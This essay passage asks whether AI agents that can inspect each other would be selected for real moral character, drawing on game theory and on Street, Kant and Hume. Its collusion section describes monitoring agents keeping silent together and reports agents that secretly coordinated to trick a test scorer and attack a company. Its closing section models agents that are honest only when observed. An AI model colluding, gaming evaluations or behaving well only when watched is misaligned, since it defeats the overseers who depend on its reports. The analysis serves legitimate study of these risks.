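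A staked deposit is a sum that the owner loses if someone shows that the agent cheated. Like the threat of losing partners, it deters cheating, but it still works in an agent's last transaction, when there are no future partners to lose. A deposit makes an agent's disposition matter less but doesn't reveal it. Deposits also depend on whoever judges the complaints, and a persuasive accuser can make an honest agent's owner lose the money.

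All these methods select among agents. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that customers already give the next job to the instance of a model that completed the last one, and that platforms cut off instances that break a rule. In training, a program can copy the instances whose actions earned a reward and drop the others. In each case, selection depends on the part of the agent's behavior that someone could see or measure. An automatic scorer that checks only whether a task is finished rewards the agent for finishing, even if a decent agent would have stopped.

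### Copies of one model, and people

Two copies of the same model may be able to predict each other without inspection, because they have the same weights and will tend to make similar decisions if they receive similar instructions. A copy can predict what its partner will do by considering the partner's situation and making the decision itself. This may work better than asking the partner, because a model's answer about how it would act can differ from how it acts.

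Suppose two copies of a model play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, and make the same choice with probability *m*. A copy that cooperates can expect 2*m* − (1 − *m*), or 3*m* − 1, and one that defects can expect 3(1 − *m*), so cooperating has the higher expected payoff if *m* is greater than 2/3. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a reason to cooperate. Some think each copy should defect whatever the other is likely to do, because its choice doesn't cause the other's. But a model that treats this as a reason to cooperate can do so with its copies without reading any code.

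The method works only within narrow limits. Two copies may make different decisions if they have different instructions, memories or tools. An agent also needs attestation or one of the statistical tests to know that its partner really is a copy, since a mimic would benefit from claiming to be one. Nor does similarity make the agents good. A dishonest model could prefer its copies as partners because it predicts that they would help it cheat everyone else.

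None of these methods lets an AI inspect a person. A person has no weights to commit to and no chip to sign a report, so an agent that deals with people has to judge them by their words, conduct and reputation, as people judge each other. This also limits what two agents can establish. Ann's agent may prove that it is running a certain program and will pay on delivery, but Ann can still switch it off before the payment is due, unless she no longer controls the money.

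## Whether inspection would make selection track moral character

If engineers solve the problems that prevent today's AI agents from verifying each other, selection among agents might reward actual virtue, whereas selection among people often rewarded the appearance of virtue. The argument for this has five premises.

1. Human partners could respond only to appearances.
2. So selection among people favoured good appearances, including those of people who deceive themselves.
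3. AI agents can verify each other's dispositions.
4. Agents that can verify a disposition reward the disposition itself.
5. The dispositions that partners reward are morally good.

The conclusion is that selection among AI agents would track moral character better than selection among people did. Selection tracks moral character if it favours agents because they are morally good, so that it would have favoured different agents if they had been the good ones. Favouring good agents by coincidence is not enough. Suppose a school admits only applicants who arrive on time, and the punctual ones happen to be the kind ones. The school gets kind pupils, but its admissions process doesn't track kindness, because it would have rejected the kind applicants if they had been late.

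### From appearances to verified dispositions

People could respond to more than appearances, since they seem to judge character better than they spot lies and often learn the truth later. Selection among people therefore probably favoured some real honesty along with the appearance of it. Self-deception may have spread too, though nobody has shown that it evolved because it helps people persuade others. AI agents that inspect each other would have to improve on a process that already worked to some extent.

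Agents can verify each other's dispositions if they are small programs written to be read. Agents that run on large neural networks can so far prove which model they are running but not what it will do, and one deviation that a partner can't see is enough to undo cooperation.

Even agents with good information may not use it well. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes experiments in which language models received a score for how similar their decisions were to their partner's. The models generally cooperated more when the score was higher, but it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful comparison or was random. They were responding to the score rather than to the similarity it was supposed to measure, much as employers respond to a confident manner.

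A verified strategy also reveals little about motives. In Glass's model, altruistic and self-interested authors chose much the same strategies, so a partner who rewards the strategy rewards both kinds of author.

### Those who cannot inspect or repay

Suppose these problems were solved, and agents rewarded exactly the dispositions their partners had. An agent choosing a partner would still mainly need to know how that partner would treat it, and would have much less reason to check how the partner treats those who can do nothing for the chooser.

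For example, suppose agents run factories along a river, and a deal between any two of them is worth 2 to each. Some agents save a further 0.5 per deal by dumping waste, which poisons a village downstream. The villagers have nothing to trade and can't read code. Every agent can see exactly which others dump, but the dumping harms none of them. With a baseline fitness of 4, dumpers have a fitness of 6.5 and clean agents 6, so dumpers who start as half the population pass 90% after 28 generations. More accurate inspection would not change any of these numbers.

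Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside his theory, which bases morality on mutual benefit. Glass observes that an agent's standing in his tournament likewise depends on whether it can interpret others' strategies, has a readable strategy of its own, and might one day be the one dividing the money. Its capacity to suffer doesn't affect the payoffs. He applies this to AI models, which currently can't stop people from deciding how much computing time the models get. The positions could reverse if AI agents came to trade mostly with each other and people had little to offer them.

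Sharing in that tournament also depends on the stronger player valuing each extra unit less than the one before. If 60 units are worth exactly twice as much as 30, sharing adds nothing to the players' total. Glass found that the always-selfish strategy then holds a quarter of the population, as does each of three conditional strategies. A powerful agent that valued each extra unit as much as the last would have less reason to share.

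The best reply is that agents can punish mistreatment of outsiders even when they aren't harmed themselves. If a share *c* of the agents on the river refuse to deal with dumpers, a dumper earns 2.5(1 − *c*) on average, which is less than a clean agent's 2 once *c* exceeds 20%. Inspection makes such a boycott much easier, because nobody has to catch the dumpers in the act.

But each refusal means giving up a deal worth 2. Clean agents that deal with everyone earn more than those that refuse, so the boycott tends to decay. Its members could prevent this by also refusing to deal with anyone who deals with dumpers. However, agents could use the same method to boycott anyone who helped the villagers. As with the folk theorem, inspection can support many arrangements, and the villagers are safe only if the enforcing agents care about them.

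Good intentions among the people who write strategies may not be enough either. In Glass's tournament, a population that protected unconditional cooperators could last when all the writers cared only about their own payoffs. It stopped being stable once about 11% of the writers cared only about everyone's total payoff, and the population that remained was the one in which unconditional cooperators die out.

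Outsiders may fare better if people do the selecting. People now decide which agents to buy, copy and retrain, and many people care about children, animals and strangers. A company that could inspect its agents could drop those that would treat outsiders badly. Selection would then favour concern for outsiders, but only to the extent that the company shared that concern, and only while people were still choosing.

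Inspection might also favor dispositions with fewer exceptions, because they are easier to verify. If an agent never lies to anyone, its partner doesn't have to worry about later becoming someone it would lie to. This could protect outsiders from being lied to, but it wouldn't protect the villagers, because a disposition to dump the waste is as easy to verify as a disposition not to.

### Collusion

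The dumpers harm the village as a side effect of their trade, but agents can also cooperate to defeat someone else. Several methods for keeping AI systems safe depend on agents exposing each other's faults. In debate, two models argue against each other so that a person can judge between them. In other schemes, one model monitors another's work.

Suppose two agents can each report the other's misconduct or keep quiet. Each does better by reporting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting. Duclaux and colleagues point out that mutual cooperation in this Prisoner's Dilemma is collusion against the people who rely on the reports. This makes the abrupt jump to full cooperation in their simulations much less encouraging, because a little more transparency can turn universal reporting into universal silence among agents that are supposed to check each other.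 Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest that designers control how much such agents can learn about one another.

Agents can also collude without reading each other's code. In July 2026, AI agents taking security tests at OpenAI found a way to communicate although they were supposed to be isolated, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to trick the program that scored their tests. Duclaux and colleagues note that some agents reportedly ended their own runs to get information for others. We would call that self-sacrifice in people, and we might admire it if it served a different cause.

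Defenders of inspection can answer that willingness to collude is a disposition too, so clients who can read agents can avoid those that have it. Suppose an auditing job pays 10 and two auditors who cover for each other gain another 2 each, so that colluders earn 12 when hired. Honest auditors will earn more on average if clients detect and reject more than a sixth of the colluders. But conspirators can also use inspection, to find agents that will keep quiet, so which type spreads depends on whether clients or conspirators do more of the choosing.

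This works only if people can read agents about as well as the agents read each other, and actually do so. OpenAI reported that its monitors were very effective at flagging the agents' plans in their written reasoning, but it ran the monitors only after those tests. Tewolde recommends that evaluations of cooperation record who benefits and who loses, because more cooperation isn't always safer.

### Threats

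Inspection can also make threats more believable. Suppose Ann's agent can erase Bill's records and demands 3 from him to leave them alone. Erasing them would lower Bill's payoff by 5 and Ann's by 1. Bill could normally ignore the demand, because Ann would lose by carrying out the threat. But if he can read in the agent's code that it will carry out the threat anyway, he does better to give up 3 than to lose 5.

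Gauthier excluded threats from his account of bargaining, partly because a rational person would not carry them out. But he also thought that people could bind themselves to cooperate even when they would gain by cheating, and anyone who can do that can presumably also bind herself to carry out a threat.

Bill's natural defence is an agent that visibly never pays. If Ann's agent checks for this first and threatens only agents that will pay, Bill is safe. Agents that refuse then do better than agents that pay, so the payers die out and threats bring in nothing. Threateners can survive, however, by behaving like everyone else until another payer comes along. A cruder threatener, which attacks everyone who refuses even at a loss to itself, is harder to deal with. An agent facing it loses 5 by refusing and 3 by paying, so selection favours paying.

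Other agents can help by refusing to trade with threateners. Suppose an ordinary deal is worth 2, and only the payers still deal with a rare threatener. The threatener gets 5 each time it meets a payer, 2 from trade and 3 from extortion, and nothing from anyone else. Threatening then beats honest trade only if more than 40% of the population pays. Such a boycott is more likely than one on behalf of the villagers, because threateners harm the agents that are choosing partners. Inspection should therefore select against extortion more effectively than against cruelty to outsiders.

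### Moral dissenters

A boycott works equally well against someone morally ahead of her society. In the United States in 1850, federal law punished anyone who helped people escape from slavery. A farmer willing to hide them needed her neighbours not to know. If hostile neighbours could have inspected her disposition, they might have stopped buying her grain, or had someone watch her barn, before anyone came to her for help.

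Disagreement can be wasteful even between agents that share most of their values. In Glass's tournament, one coalition punishes unconditional cooperators, while the Chivalry agents defend those cooperators. Whenever the two groups meet, they lose 40% of the possible total. Glass points out that the loss is so large partly because his players can only share equally or keep everything. If they could show disapproval by giving slightly less, the loss would shrink more than tenfold.

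Inspection may also help dissenters by letting them find each other. In a population where one agent in a hundred is a dissenter and the rest shun dissenters, a dissenter paired at random earns 0.02 per meeting on average, while the others earn nearly 2. If dissenters can recognise each other and choose their partners, they can also earn 2. A small group could then survive in a hostile population, as the cautious cooperators with a secret handshake could.

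If a society could read minds, most of the people it shunned would probably not be morally ahead of it. A town that could detect the farmer could also detect its swindlers, and it might have many more swindlers than people like the farmer. But inspection enforces the inspectors' current standards, including the mistaken ones. Because a society learns from its dissenters, losing even a few of them could do lasting harm out of proportion to their number.

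### Selection and moral truth

All these objections assume that people can recognise a good disposition when selection fails to favour it. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) gives reason to doubt this. She argues against moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. She begins with the judgements, made almost everywhere, that people should protect their children, return help and shun those who harm them. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants. If people had evolved more like lions, men might have felt called upon to kill other men's infants and, on reflection, thought it right.

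Realists must then explain how selection's influence on our moral judgements relates to the moral truth. If there is no relation, Street argues, trusting those judgements is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat, where we might arrive but only by luck. Careful reflection wouldn't solve the problem, because we test each moral judgement against others that selection also shaped.

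Realists argue instead that selection tracked the truth, because ancestors who could grasp moral truths survived better. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. On her account, judging that we should return help works rather like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface, because it links a situation to a response that led to more descendants. This explains why the judgement is common without assuming that it is true.

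Her argument applies to inspectable agents. Suppose agents that repay favours spread because partners read their code, see that they will repay, and choose them. This fully explains why they spread, without assuming that repaying favours is right. Even if it were wrong, partners would still gain from being repaid and would choose the same agents. More accurate inspection would tie rewards more closely to an agent's actual disposition, but not to whether that disposition is morally good.

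Another philosopher, Richard Joyce, made a related argument in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). He imagined a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Someone who discovers that his belief came from such a pill should stop relying on it until he finds other evidence, even though it may be true. The same caution applies if we feel that the right side won when conditional cooperators win a tournament. We descend from people who did well by returning favours, so we would probably feel this whether or not it was true.

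Realists have defended both options. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking hypothesis fail and that the hypothesis is less implausible than most philosophers assume. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, takes a particular moral claim and argues that realists can accept one horn of Street's dilemma if the claim is true and the other if it is false, so the dilemma raises no new problem for them.

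A moral realist can assume a moral truth and work out where selection would lead, without claiming that selection tracks that truth. Suppose suffering is bad. Injuries hurt, and selection made animals avoid injury, so it made them avoid something bad even though nothing detected the badness. Similarly, if keeping agreements is good, selection for agents that keep them will favour agents that are good in this respect.

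That would still not be tracking, since selection would have favoured the same agents even if keeping agreements had been wrong. For many practical purposes this hardly matters. Someone who is confident that honesty is good, and who finds that inspection makes honest agents more common, has a reason to want inspection. It matters in cases like the river, where agents can be profitable partners without being good. Selection for profitable partners doesn't disfavour the dumpers there, whereas selection that tracked goodness would.

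### If fair cooperation is most of morality

The premise that partners reward morally good dispositions looks much stronger to contractarians, who hold that moral rules are the ones people would agree to for mutual benefit. If Gauthier is right, there is no moral truth beyond those rules for selection to miss. An agent that reliably cooperates on fair terms then has most of what morality requires. Such cooperation includes much of ordinary decency, such as telling the truth, keeping promises and doing one's share of the work.

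But selection among readable agents doesn't necessarily favour fair terms. Ann's program defected 60% of the time against one that always cooperated, and this arrangement was stable even though Bill could read it perfectly well. Gauthier would reject the arrangement because he requires that nobody come to the bargain with advantages gained by making others worse off. His rule is attractive, but agents would follow it only if enough of them refused to deal on any other terms.

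Some philosophers have made the imagined agreement fairer by limiting what the parties know. John Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they did not know whether they would be rich or poor, talented or disabled. They would have reason to protect the weak, because any of them might turn out to be weak. Mutual inspection does the opposite, because it shows each agent how strong the other is, how badly it needs the deal and how much it will give up.

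Other contractarians apply the theory to only part of morality. T. M. Scanlon, for example, allowed that our reasons not to torture an animal may come from outside the part his contract covers. The premise about good dispositions might then be mostly true of dealings between agents that can help and hurt each other, but unsupported for dealings with anyone else.

Street escapes her own dilemma by rejecting realism. She thinks that what is good depends ultimately on the attitudes of those who value things. Selection can then shape both our attitudes and what is good for us to do, so there is no coincidence to explain. But AI agents shaped by competition might end up with attitudes very unlike ours. Given those attitudes, they could have good reasons for conduct that we had excellent reasons to prevent.

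### The shopkeeper and the knave

Even if selection does make agents honest, and honesty is good, it is still an open question whether an agent that is honest because honesty is rewarded has a virtue. Immanuel Kant discussed a similar case in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), that of a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. His customers get honest service, but Kant thinks his conduct has no moral worth if he keeps to the price only because it is good for business.

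In 1751 David Hume described a cleverer character, the "sensible knave", who accepts that honesty is the best general policy and follows it except on the rare occasions when cheating is profitable and safe. Hume admitted that such a man would be hard to argue out of his view if he felt no aversion to treachery. But Hume thought that the knave gives up an honest person's peace of mind for "worthless toys and gewgaws", and that knaves tend to become greedy and get caught.

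The knave cheats only when he can't be caught. If partners can inspect his AI agent and see what it would do in such a case, he has to send one that would be honest there too. His own character doesn't change. He chooses an honest agent out of self-interest, just as Kant's shopkeeper charges everyone the same price because it is good for business.

The agent may deserve more credit than its owner does. It spread because it was profitable, but that doesn't mean it acts for profit, just as kind people aren't calculating merely because kindness evolved. An agent that returns an overpayment because the money belongs to the customer is closer to being virtuous than one that returns it because partners have read its code. Selection can separate the two only if they would act differently in some situation that partners care about. Partners may well care if they expect the inspections to stop one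 day, but otherwise they can accept either agent.

### Assurance and trust

The psychologists Toshio and Midori Yamagishi (1994) distinguish assurance from trust. Assurance is the expectation that someone will cooperate because the incentives favor it. Trust is a tendency to expect good conduct from someone when we have incomplete information about him. A manufacturer that has bought from the same supplier for thirty years may have assurance without much trust, because the supplier would lose too much by cheating.

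Assurance ties people to the partners they already have. *Trust as a Booster* (Reiersen, 2017) models Toshio Yamagishi's idea that networks of familiar partners protect their members from cheats but cut them off from larger markets. Suppose a deal inside a network is worth 2, and a deal with a stranger is worth 4 if he is honest and −1 if he isn't. Someone who can't tell which strangers are honest should leave the network only if more than 60% of them are. An agent that could inspect strangers would deal only with the honest ones, so it would need neither a familiar network nor trust.

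Platforms can also give AI agents assurance without inspection of character. Tewolde reports on CoopEval, experiments in which six language models played several games, most of which set individual gain against joint gain. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (full cooperation), the models averaged 0.07 with no help. They reached 0.70 when they could let a mediator choose for them, and 0.80 when they could sign contracts that moved payoffs between them according to what each did. Showing the models a partner's recent record raised the average only to 0.32. Adding the records of the partner's former partners lowered it to 0.23, perhaps because the models couldn't make good use of so much information.

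Tewolde and colleagues then let successful models become more common. With nothing added to support cooperation, the only model that sometimes cooperated died out, but contracts or mediation made cooperation almost complete. Tewolde calls these arrangements "morality-agnostic" because they work on agents that care only about themselves.

Contracts help cooperation, but they weaken the case that selection will favour good character. A contract can make a selfish courier deliver parcels as reliably as a decent one, so the decent courier has no advantage in the work it covers. The contract probably doesn't include instructions for finding the customer collapsed in his hallway. If the selfish courier goes on to the next address and finishes her round sooner, she may even get more work. As contracts improve, customers gain less by also looking for good character.

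### An agent that is never unobserved

An agent whose every action is recorded is in the opposite position to the wearer of Gyges's ring. It always behaves well, and it may never face a situation that would show what it would do in private. It can still be virtuous, just as a woman who believes that God sees everything can still feed a beggar because he is hungry. Whether she would feed him if she lost her faith depends on what she is like now, even if she never loses it.

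But recording what agents do is a poor substitute for inspecting their dispositions. Suppose some agents are always honest and others are honest only when watched. If the recording never fails, both kinds earn 2 from each dealing and selection favors neither. Now suppose it fails in 1% of dealings, and only the agents notice. Those that are honest only when watched gain an extra 1 each time, so they average 2.01. If these payoffs are added to a baseline fitness of 4, their share of the population would rise from half to 90% in about 1,320 generations. That is more than 25,000 years for people, but less than four years for programs that someone copies and selects every day.

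Partners able to read dispositions could stop this by checking what each agent would do if the recording failed. They would have a reason to check as long as they thought the recording might fail. If they were certain it never would, a better character would bring them no extra benefit, so they would have no reason to reward it.
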